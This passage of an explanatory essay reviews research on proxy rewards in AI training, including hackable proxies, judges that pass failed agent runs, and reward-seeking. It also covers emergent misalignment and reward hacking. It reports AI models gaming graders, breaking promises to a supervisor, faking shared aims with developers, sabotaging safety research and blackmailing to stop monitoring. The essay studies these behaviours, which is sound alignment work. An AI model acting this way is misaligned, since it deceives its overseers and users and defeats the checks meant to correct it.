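Reducing beauty from 3 to 2 adds 0.42 units of happiness, but reducing it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08. Someone who cared about both would have stopped long before beauty reached 0, but the proxy still scores the last 0.08 as an improvement.

At (2, 2), there are enough spare resources to raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, so the value could reach 6 before falling back to 4.25. Even when maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing, stopping sooner may be better still.

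Neth compares such losses with what must be sacrificed to avoid them. Maximising happiness alone gives a result 2.4 units below the best state, so it would be worth sacrificing up to 2.4 units to find out what people really value and maximise that instead.

### When omission does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for the conditions under which omitting a feature is bound to do harm, and found one called compactness. Roughly, it means that for any standard, however low, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or falls below the standard. This definition ignores the features' minimum levels. They expect compactness where trade-offs get worse as they continue, for instance because people care less about an extra unit of something when they already have plenty of it.

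Neth's example satisfies this condition because happiness can never exceed 4.32, however far beauty falls. If the minimum for beauty were −100 instead of 0, maximising happiness would leave a total of about −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this result generalises exactly when compactness holds. Maximising any proxy that omits a feature then eventually pushes value below any given level, provided that the omitted feature can fall far enough.

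Neth objects that this proviso matters a great deal. Compactness holds in the two-feature example, but the value still rises from (2, 2) because beauty can't fall below 0. Compactness is therefore too weak a condition to guarantee harm.

Neth also argues that compactness is too strong a condition, because it rules out every measure of value that has a floor. Suppose we convert the totals in the example to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of the states. Compactness then fails, because every state meets a standard set at the floor. But maximising happiness sacrifices beauty exactly as before. Both objections seem right, the second because whether an omission does harm shouldn't depend on the choice of scale.

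Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best achievable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Maximising the proxy minimises every omitted feature. It therefore can't lead to the best state if Minimal Balance holds, and it eventually leaves things worse than at the start if Actual Balance holds. In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best state contains 3.32 units of beauty. Actual Balance holds when starting from (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when starting from (2, 2).

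These conditions also suit values that have no natural unit, such as goodness, because Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it states that losing the feature would be worse than the status quo. It is still useful because people can try to judge whether that is true in a particular case, whereas few could say whether their values satisfy compactness.

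### A model scored only on truthfulness

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on truthfulness alone, so the score omits kindness, relevance and completeness, among other things. Minimal Balance then means that the best chatbots the developer could build all have more than the minimum of at least one omitted quality. That is almost certainly true, since the best chatbot would surely answer the question it was asked.

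Actual Balance means that today's chatbot has some quality the proxy omits, and that any chatbot lacking it would be worse than today's, however truthful it was. This is very plausible for relevance. It is less clear for kindness, because it depends on how accurate the present model is. If a warm chatbot gets a third of its medical facts wrong, replacing it with a cold and accurate one could be an improvement. But if it is already mostly accurate, the loss of kindness could easily outweigh the remaining gain in accuracy.

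In a similar experiment, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025, *Learning to Reason for Factuality*) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers. A program split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. One version of the reward was essentially the share of claims the search results supported. Other versions added a reward for detail (the number of supported claims), a reward for relevance, or both. The relevance reward went to answers an AI judge rated better than the original model's. The researchers then used GPT-4o to compare the trained models' answers with the original model's.

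| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Accuracy | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

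Training on accuracy alone made the answers much more accurate but slightly worse overall. Training on detail as well raised accuracy further but made the answers less useful, because the model padded them with true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

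This is good evidence that training can sacrifice an omitted quality, but the loss was far from total. GPT-4o still preferred the accuracy-only model's answers 43.5% of the time. Training made only one pass through about 4,000 prompts, whereas the theorem concerns the end point of unlimited optimisation. The recovery after adding relevance is less impressive than it looks, because the reward and the final test both used AI judges to compare answers with the original model's. Chen and colleagues used different judges, but no people checked the results.

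A longer list of criteria can still omit something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained models with a strong grader on medical and scientific rubrics. Judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers suspect that the rubrics mainly rewarded the model for including things, which encouraged longer answers with more claims. They describe their evidence for this as correlational.

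Omission is probably not the whole explanation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found that a judge without a rubric preferred the untrained model. It then kept every criterion the same and changed only how the verdicts were combined. Grouping criteria so that an answer had to meet all of those in a group recovered a third of the loss, and having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. A developer who responded to every bad result by adding criteria would have missed these improvements.

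### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Ideally, an incomplete proxy would still be safe, meaning that raising it never lowered the true value. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but have a lower true value, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although it gives no credit for the kitchen, it never scores a worse result above a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

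A proxy with inexact weights can also be safe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen (2 against 1) even though they are worth less (2.5 against 3).

This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Under the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, has an average proxy score of 0.6 and an average true value of 0.6. A robot that cleans the attic on 50% of days and the kitchen every day has a lower average proxy score, 0.5, but a higher average true value, 1.5.

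Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This holds even among policies with nearly the highest proxy score. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and outside those two cases, some small change in these frequencies raises one reward and lowers the other.

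Language models choose their words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by tiny amounts. The theorem assumes that those probabilities can vary freely, which is only roughly true of a real network. Still, given the theorem, a reward for truthfulness alone is very unlikely to be unhackable with respect to everything people want from a chatbot.

The result is different for a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the policies don't all behave alike, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Some simplified score would therefore be safe for a developer choosing among twenty finished models, but the developer can't tell from the proof whether the score they are using is safe.

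Calling a proxy hackable is a weak criticism, though, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy neglects the dishes and solves climate change, but nobody would worry that training had missed that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls requiring unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for the true reward.

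*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the resulting definition for a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. This resembles the comparison in Actual Balance. If the starting state is treated as the reference policy, maximising happiness counts as hacking from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). This definition seems more useful to developers, who mainly want to know whether training could leave them with something worse than they already had.

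### One wrong state can be enough

A developer might try to avoid disaster by checking that an AI system's values agree with people's almost everywhere. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show how demanding this check would have to be. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and people rate each from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable). The developer accepts any system whose ratings differ from people's in no more than a certain share of states.

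A system's values are called catastrophic if strong enough optimisation always brings human value down to its lowest level, whatever the method or starting point. If people rate no state as perfect, and don't rate all states the same, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it disagrees with them about only one state. An example is a proxy that copies all of people's ratings but gives the worst state a perfect 1.

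Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction. The system controls two switches, and the trains crash if both turn.

| State of the junction | Human rating | System's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The system rates three of the four states exactly as people do, but it will cause the crash because it rates that state highest. With 20 switches there would be over a million states, so a check that tolerated one error in 100,000 would still allow ten errors.

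Perfect states make the check somewhat easier to pass safely. If people rated "both trains go straight" as 1, a catastrophic proxy would have to lower that rating as well as raise the crash's. In general, if people use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic proxy must differ from their ratings on every perfect state and at least one other. This is reassuring if a large share of states are perfect. If only one of a million states is perfect, the developer can tolerate just one error instead of none.

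Cross and colleagues also consider a world that varies continuously, where the developer can tolerate small differences in ratings and tests states at random. However strict the limits, there is still a catastrophic proxy that matches human values almost everywhere but has a narrow spike at the worst state, which random tests will probably miss.

They admit that this proxy isn't very natural. A system that learned human values from examples would have no obvious reason to make a single exception for the worst state. The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on a high rate of agreement, but it doesn't show that the spike is likely. Ordinary mistakes probably affect whole groups of similar cases, as when a grader can't recognise false reassurance. Testers are much more likely to find a mistake like that, provided they test the right kind of case.

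### When the proxy includes everything

A proxy that includes every feature people care about can still cause the problem if it weighs them wrongly. Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every such feature but trade the features off differently than people would. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant, and its objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it could serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

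Their theorem concerns states in which no feature can rise without another falling. If resources limit how much of everything is possible, then for any such state, some proxy of this kind leads there. At worst, miscalibrated weights therefore lead to whichever of these efficient states people like least. That may be bad, but it is usually better than the worst possible state, since the system doesn't waste resources.

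Neth's two-feature example shows how wrong the weights have to be. Suppose the proxy is happiness plus beauty multiplied by some weight. The correct weight is 1, and maximising the proxy with other weights gives these results:

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

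Halving the correct weight loses less than 3% of the value. A weight of 0.05 is no better than leaving beauty out. In this example, a very rough measure of an omitted feature is much better than none, as long as its weight isn't tiny. Errors in the weight can matter more with other trade-offs. If two features could replace each other at a constant rate, even a slightly wrong weight might push one of them to its minimum.

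The results of Chen and colleagues fit this pattern. Their last two rewards in the table contained the same three terms, but when the weight on detail was increased from 0.01 to 0.1, GPT-4o no longer preferred the trained model to the original.

### How likely and how soon

None of these theorems gives the probability of a bad outcome. Cross and colleagues point out that estimating it would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of values. Learning methods seem to favour simple patterns, which might make strange exceptions rare. But how simple a pattern is depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody knows which language best captures the kind of simplicity that neural networks favour.

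The theorems also don't cover how fast optimisation proceeds. The result about omitted features describes only where it ends. In Neth's example, if the system uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty, the value rises from 6 to 6.58 and doesn't drop below its starting level until a third of the beauty has gone. A developer who stopped before then would have gained from an incomplete proxy. Neth accepts that proxies often help in the short run, which is why stopping early or changing the proxy can work if someone notices the decline in time.

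Real systems may also be unable to reach the states that the theorems describe. A model may not find a way to maximise facts at the expense of kindness, or habits from earlier training may keep it from doing so. This protection weakens as models become more capable and developers optimise them harder.

The effect also depends on where the model starts. Training a poor chatbot on truthfulness alone is like starting from (2, 2), where there is much to gain and little to lose. A good chatbot starts closer to (3, 3), so the same narrow score that helped an early model could make a later one worse, even if the score is still as accurate.

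## How a score can rise without the value rising

A developer can learn from old data how closely a score has tracked the intended value, but not whether this will continue once training pushes the score up. The score stays useful if the only practical way for the model to raise it is to give better answers. If there is an easier way, the model will tend to learn it, and the score will rise without the answers improving.

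### How a sign can be connected to a value

Sometimes the value causes the sign. A nurse who is worried about a patient may phone the next day to ask how they are, and the call is a sign of concern because concern produced it. If the hospital made its nurses more concerned, the number of calls would rise.

A sign and a value can also occur together because something else causes both. A careful writer will probably format a reply about headaches neatly and remember to list the emergency symptoms. Neat replies are then safer on average, but making a reply neater doesn't add the symptoms.

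Finally, the sign may have a cause other than the value. The hospital could order its nurses to phone every patient and read from a script. The nurses would make more calls but be no more concerned than before. This can happen even though concern does cause calls, so a sign isn't a reliable target just because the value causes it. The other causes must also be unavailable or harder to use.

A high correlation doesn't rule out such a cause. Suppose again that a score is value plus an independent discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$, and that the discrepancy comes from whatever else pleases the grader, such as confident wording. If $\xi$ varies 0.3 times as much as $G$ (in standard deviations), the correlation between score and value is 0.96. This correlation depends on how much $\xi$ varied among the old answers, not on how far training can raise it. If adding a point of $\xi$ takes less training than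 adding a point of $G$, most of the gain in score will probably come from $\xi$. Wang and colleagues think this is usually the case, because a model can produce surface features more easily than it can improve its reasoning.

Scoring part of the value itself, such as whether a reply names the emergency symptoms, helps because a reply that meets this criterion does some of what we value. But the reward depends on the grader's verdict, and the grader may give the same verdict to a reply that only seems to name the symptoms.

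### Heart drugs that suppressed the warning sign

Medicine has a well-measured example of what can go wrong when people act on a sign. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, hoping to prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, kept only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, and then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the results for 1,498 patients after an average of ten months.

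| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. If damaged heart muscle had caused both the extra beats and the deaths, suppressing the beats would not have changed the number of deaths, so the drugs must have harmed patients in some other way. Most likely, they slowed electrical signals through damaged muscle, which can set off a fatal rhythm.

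Raising a score without raising the value may therefore be useless, or it may do harm. We can't tell which from the score, because everyone who entered the main part of the trial had responded well by that measure. More data on untreated patients wouldn't have shown what the drugs did either, so the researchers had to give people the drugs and count the deaths.

### Raters who approve more wrong answers

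A person's approval of an answer depends on at least two things: whether the answer is right and whether it looks right. Training on approval can therefore make answers right more often, or only make them look right more often.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 10 are wrong but convincing, and 40 are obviously wrong. A rater approves the 60 that are right or convincing. Training then eliminates the obvious mistakes by turning 20 into right answers and 20 into convincing wrong ones. Approval rises from 60 to 100, but right answers rise only from 50 to 70. The rater approved 10 of the 50 wrong answers before training and approves all 30 afterwards. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training removes the mistakes the rater can see and leaves the rest.

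In this example the model improved, even though the rater now catches none of its mistakes. A rise in rater error alone therefore doesn't show that training did harm. Researchers also have to measure whether the answers got better.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues compared people's judgments of a model's answers with whether the answers were correct, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage or solution to a programming problem. After training, the models convinced people more often but were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programming problems.

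This evidence now looks weaker. Researchers including Micah Carroll later reviewed the study's code and reported bugs that they believed had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The general worry doesn't depend on this study, since people also rate flattering replies more highly than frank ones. But it is still unclear how often ordinary training makes raters worse at spotting factual mistakes.

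### Rewarding the look of a legal answer

*Better Call Reward*, in which a legal model's accuracy fell as its score rose, isolates the effect of rewarding signs of good legal work, because its reward contained nothing else. The researchers scored each answer on its citations, legal terms and length, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. The citations in a lawyer's opinion usually come from working through the relevant cases, but a language model can write a citation without doing that work.

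The questions had yes-or-no answers, and the model was supposed to state its answer on the last line. The table shows the results for 320 test questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Stated an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Right, when it stated one | 55.6% | 65.7% |
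| Right overall | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Nearly all of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers rather than wrong ones, likely because of the length limit in training. Each response could contain at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words. The model's responses grew until they reached the limit, and many probably stopped before the last line.

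The researchers could not tell whether the model had also become less inclined to state an answer, which training did not reward. Running the trained model with a higher limit would separate the two explanations. The 65.7% is also poor evidence that the model's legal reasoning remained intact, because it comes from only about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, the model stated an answer five times and was right once.

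As with the heart drugs, the intervention itself did harm. The extra words took the place of the answer, whereas with enough room they would only have been useless. Length had the smallest weight of the three features, so even a minor part of a reward can cause much of the harm.

The researchers tried a tougher check on the citations, an automated test of whether each case name had the right form. Every name they extracted from the trained model's answers passed, but the test could not show whether the cases existed or supported the argument.

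No sensible developer would train a legal model on a reward that ignores whether its answers are correct. The experiment shows how rewarding the signs of a value can destroy the value itself, but not how often this happens in practice. A more realistic danger is a grader that is meant to judge whether the work is correct but relies partly on how it is written.

### AI judges that pass fluent failures

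*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. In one test, an agent handled simulated customer-service requests for shops and airlines. A program could check the final state of the database to see whether the agent had done what the customer wanted. The judge, another copy of the same small language model, saw only the record of the conversation and the agent's actions.

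An agent normally ends a completed booking with a polished confirmation, but it may write the same confirmation after the booking has failed. In one study, a judge using a generic rubric passed 17.3% of the failed runs. The researchers then had a program repeatedly revise the rubric, using runs whose true outcomes were known, and the figure fell to 11.5% on new tasks.

That is a third fewer false passes, although the paper describes it as about half. The difference is only three runs, so it could easily be chance. The two rubrics did not differ significantly in how often their verdicts matched the true outcomes. The study is better evidence that judges make this mistake than that the new rubric corrects it, and a larger judge might well make the mistake less often.

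Quinn and colleagues argue that a false pass is the more serious error, because it can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only leads to another attempt. False passes are particularly bad in training. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, four succeed and six fail, and the judge passes one of the failures. Five attempts get a reward of 1 and five get 0, so GRPO gives each of the five that passed an advantage of +1, and the failure is reinforced as much as each real success. The 17.3% was measured before anyone had trained an agent on the judge's verdicts, and such training would probably raise it.

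### Models that work out what the grader wants

A model can develop all of these failures without detecting that it has a grader. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, so long answers or polished confirmations can become habits. But a model could also learn to infer what its grader rewards and produce it. This is closer to the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which an agent with its own goals exploits the proxy.

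If the grader is replaced by one who prefers short answers, a model with a habit of writing long ones will keep writing them, at least until further training breaks the habit, but a model that works out what the grader wants will switch as soon as it learns of the change.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this difference to measure reward-seeking, defined as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking if the grader rewards what the developer wants. For example, two models could give identical replies listing the symptoms that make a headache an emergency, one because the user needs them and the other because the grader checks for them.

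The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the grader against somebody else:

1. They generated a collection of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as though graders reward one style of programming and users prefer another. A second collection reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each collection.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used a given style. This difference, counted as positive when it favours the grader, is the "grader gap".

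Making the grader's preferences conflict with the user's matters because a model that learns only that graders like some style might infer that users like it too. The researchers conveyed the preferences through documents instead of stating them in the prompt, because a model may suspect that such a prompt is a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

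They applied the method to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader gap tended to grow during training, though the amount varied by test. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or either against an invented EU law. Training had therefore not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

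Another experiment tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then discover that its task required the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

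| What the documents claimed the grader rewards | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 16 | 78 |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it was trained on any documents as it did after training on those about task completion, so those documents did not make it less honest. After it learned from other documents that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though the same documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Its honesty depended on what the grader rewarded rather than on what its developer wanted.

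The early model broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either percentage.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, describes two checks on the method. They trained three models to favour the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks each model most strongly favoured the party it had been trained to favour. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tasks. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

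These checks are good evidence that the method measures what it is supposed to. But the results for o3 come from a single training run and don't describe the model OpenAI released, which did receive safety training. That training might have reduced reward-seeking, or it might only have taught the model what safety graders look for. A high score on an honesty test can't show which happened, because a reward-seeking model that recognises the test will also score well.

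### When training favours reward-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that reward-seeking might grow during training because a way of thinking that applies everywhere gets reinforced more often than one that applies to only a few tasks.

This effect could be strong, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose each round of training on a task doubles the weight of every strategy that scores well on it, and training lasts 12 rounds. At the start, reward-seeking is 1,000 times rarer than a trick that works on only one task. If all 12 rounds use that task, both strategies double 12 times and reward-seeking stays 1,000 times rarer. If the rounds use 12 different tasks, the trick doubles only once, and reward-seeking ends up about twice as common as the trick. This assumes that whatever the model learns about graders on one task carries over fully to the others.

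*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Even if reward-seeking is made much rarer at the start, enough variety in the training tasks can make it dominant by the end. The o3 results are consistent with this but don't test it, because they come from earlier and later stages of one run, not from runs with different amounts of variety.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like these instead of relying on invented numbers.

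Training on varied tasks doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over good behaviour, because trying to do what the developer intended is also a strategy that applies to every task. Suppose there are 12 tasks, and a strategy becomes twice as common each time it is rewarded. If all 12 graders reward exactly what the developer intended, both strategies double 12 times and their ratio stays the same. But if two of the graders reward something else, doing what the developer intended doubles only 10 times, and the ratio of reward-seeking to it ends up four times as high as at the start.

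## What models learn beyond the behaviour that was rewarded

Even when every grader rewards exactly what the developer intended, the developer can't tell from the scores why a model behaves well. Suppose a developer rewards a chatbot for accurate replies about headaches until it gives them reliably. The chatbot might now care about truth, in the minimal sense that it chooses replies that leave people with accurate beliefs, whether or not anyone checks. It might be imitating a truthful character, like the careful doctors in the text it learned from. Or it might be working out what its grader rewards and producing that.

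These dispositions all earn the same reward as long as the grader is right, and a GRPO update uses only the reward. The table shows when they would lead to different replies.

| Situation | Caring about truth | Imitating a truthful character | Pleasing the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's answer key is right | Accurate reply | Accurate reply | Accurate reply |
| The model can tell that the key contains an error | Accurate reply | Accurate reply | Repeats the error |
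| The assistant gave reckless advice earlier in the conversation | Corrects the advice | May carry on as a reckless character | Depends on what the grader seems to want |

A real model may well have a mixture of these dispositions. Training can separate them only if it includes situations where they lead to different replies and the grader scores the better reply higher. Otherwise, the outcome depends on which disposition earlier training made easiest to learn.

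### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) first demonstrated this problem in simple video games. The researchers trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what was rewarded in training.

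The reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. The problem came from the training levels, where going right always led to the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

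A few well-chosen examples can make a large difference, but whoever chooses them has to know which behaviours to distinguish. A chatbot rewarded for accurate medical answers might learn to repeat whatever is on medical websites. Correcting this requires examples where the websites are wrong, but a grader who relies on the same websites will mark those examples incorrectly.

### Emergent misalignment

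In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow fault can change its behaviour almost everywhere. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with replies that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. They called this emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of its discoverers, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast that such a model may deceive people, give malicious advice and even praise the Nazis.

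In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and tried other kinds of bad data. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned on a test of 44 prompts, while training it on the correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

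A reasoning model, o3-mini, also became misaligned when it was rewarded for giving inaccurate answers. The grader supplied only a score for each answer, so the model had no malicious text to copy. The broader misbehaviour probably drew on something the model had already learned.

The misbehaviour is often rare. *Position* (2026), which argues that research in this area needs stronger evidence, cites a rate of 4.0% for a model trained on insecure code. In its own experiments, training on unusual but harmless preferences produced similar rates. Of the coherent answers to eight standard questions, 5.9% were misaligned after training on odd aesthetic tastes and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. Malicious data therefore isn't necessary for misalignment at this level, which makes it harder to say what the model learned from the insecure code.

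Evans's leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes the character the model is playing. Models learn from text by many kinds of people, and chatbot training picks out a helpful assistant from among them. If the assistant starts writing sabotaged code, it could be someone who is malicious only about Python or someone who is malicious in general. Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of the two:

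$$\frac{P(\text{general} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{narrow})} \times \frac{P(\text{general})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

Both characters would write the sabotaged code, so the first ratio on the right is about 1. If generally malicious characters were ten times as common in the original text, they would still be ten times as likely after training. Neural networks don't literally apply Bayes' rule, but the comparison explains why a large change in character can be easier to learn than a small one.

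It also fits another of Evans's experiments. His team trained a model on recipes that were normal unless they included seafood, when they also contained something harmful. A generally malicious cook would have made the meat dishes harmful too, so these data fit a narrower character better. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing. When the question specified the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships, which a safety test that never mentioned the sea would have missed.

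Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, and found ten features that strongly affected misalignment. The most effective, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

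### Doubts about a single evil character

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that harmful training makes a model switch to an evil persona. Before any harmful training, they measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the model's internal representations. After training, the model gave more evil answers to the prompts that had been closer. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. When they instead told models to play an evil character, distance made no difference.

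Misalignment was also 52.5% lower on average when the same content was written as code instead of advice. The internal changes produced by bad medical and bad financial advice pointed in similar directions (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

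This is good evidence against a single "evil" dial that works in every model. It is weaker evidence against characters in general, because a character could be tied to particular settings, as the seafood model's was. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that misalignment was broad but uneven. They tried various training schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. That supports Evans's view that the broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one.

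Apparent fixes for misalignment need the same caution. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with just 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) seemed to find a stronger fix, in which about 40 examples of good financial advice made a model behave well and resist further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Evans's team found that corrective training can also leave misalignment that reappears when a prompt resembles the original bad data.

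### What models learn from cheating

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. In 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid studied the effects by giving a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then training it in the company's real coding environments, where those tricks worked. Around the time the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other ways, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers had it help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

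Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the pattern in *Shallow Beliefs*, training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so a correct program would fail. The instructions hinted at tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. Five models learned to cheat, and by the end of training they did so almost every time. They scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on an average of ten measures of misalignment, which included blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system and framing a colleague. Models that never learned to cheat scored clearly lower.

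Another version used inoculation prompting, in which the instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated and earned rewards for it, but they ended up about as well behaved as models that had never cheated. The same rewarded behaviour can therefore teach a model different things, depending on what the behaviour seems to mean during training.

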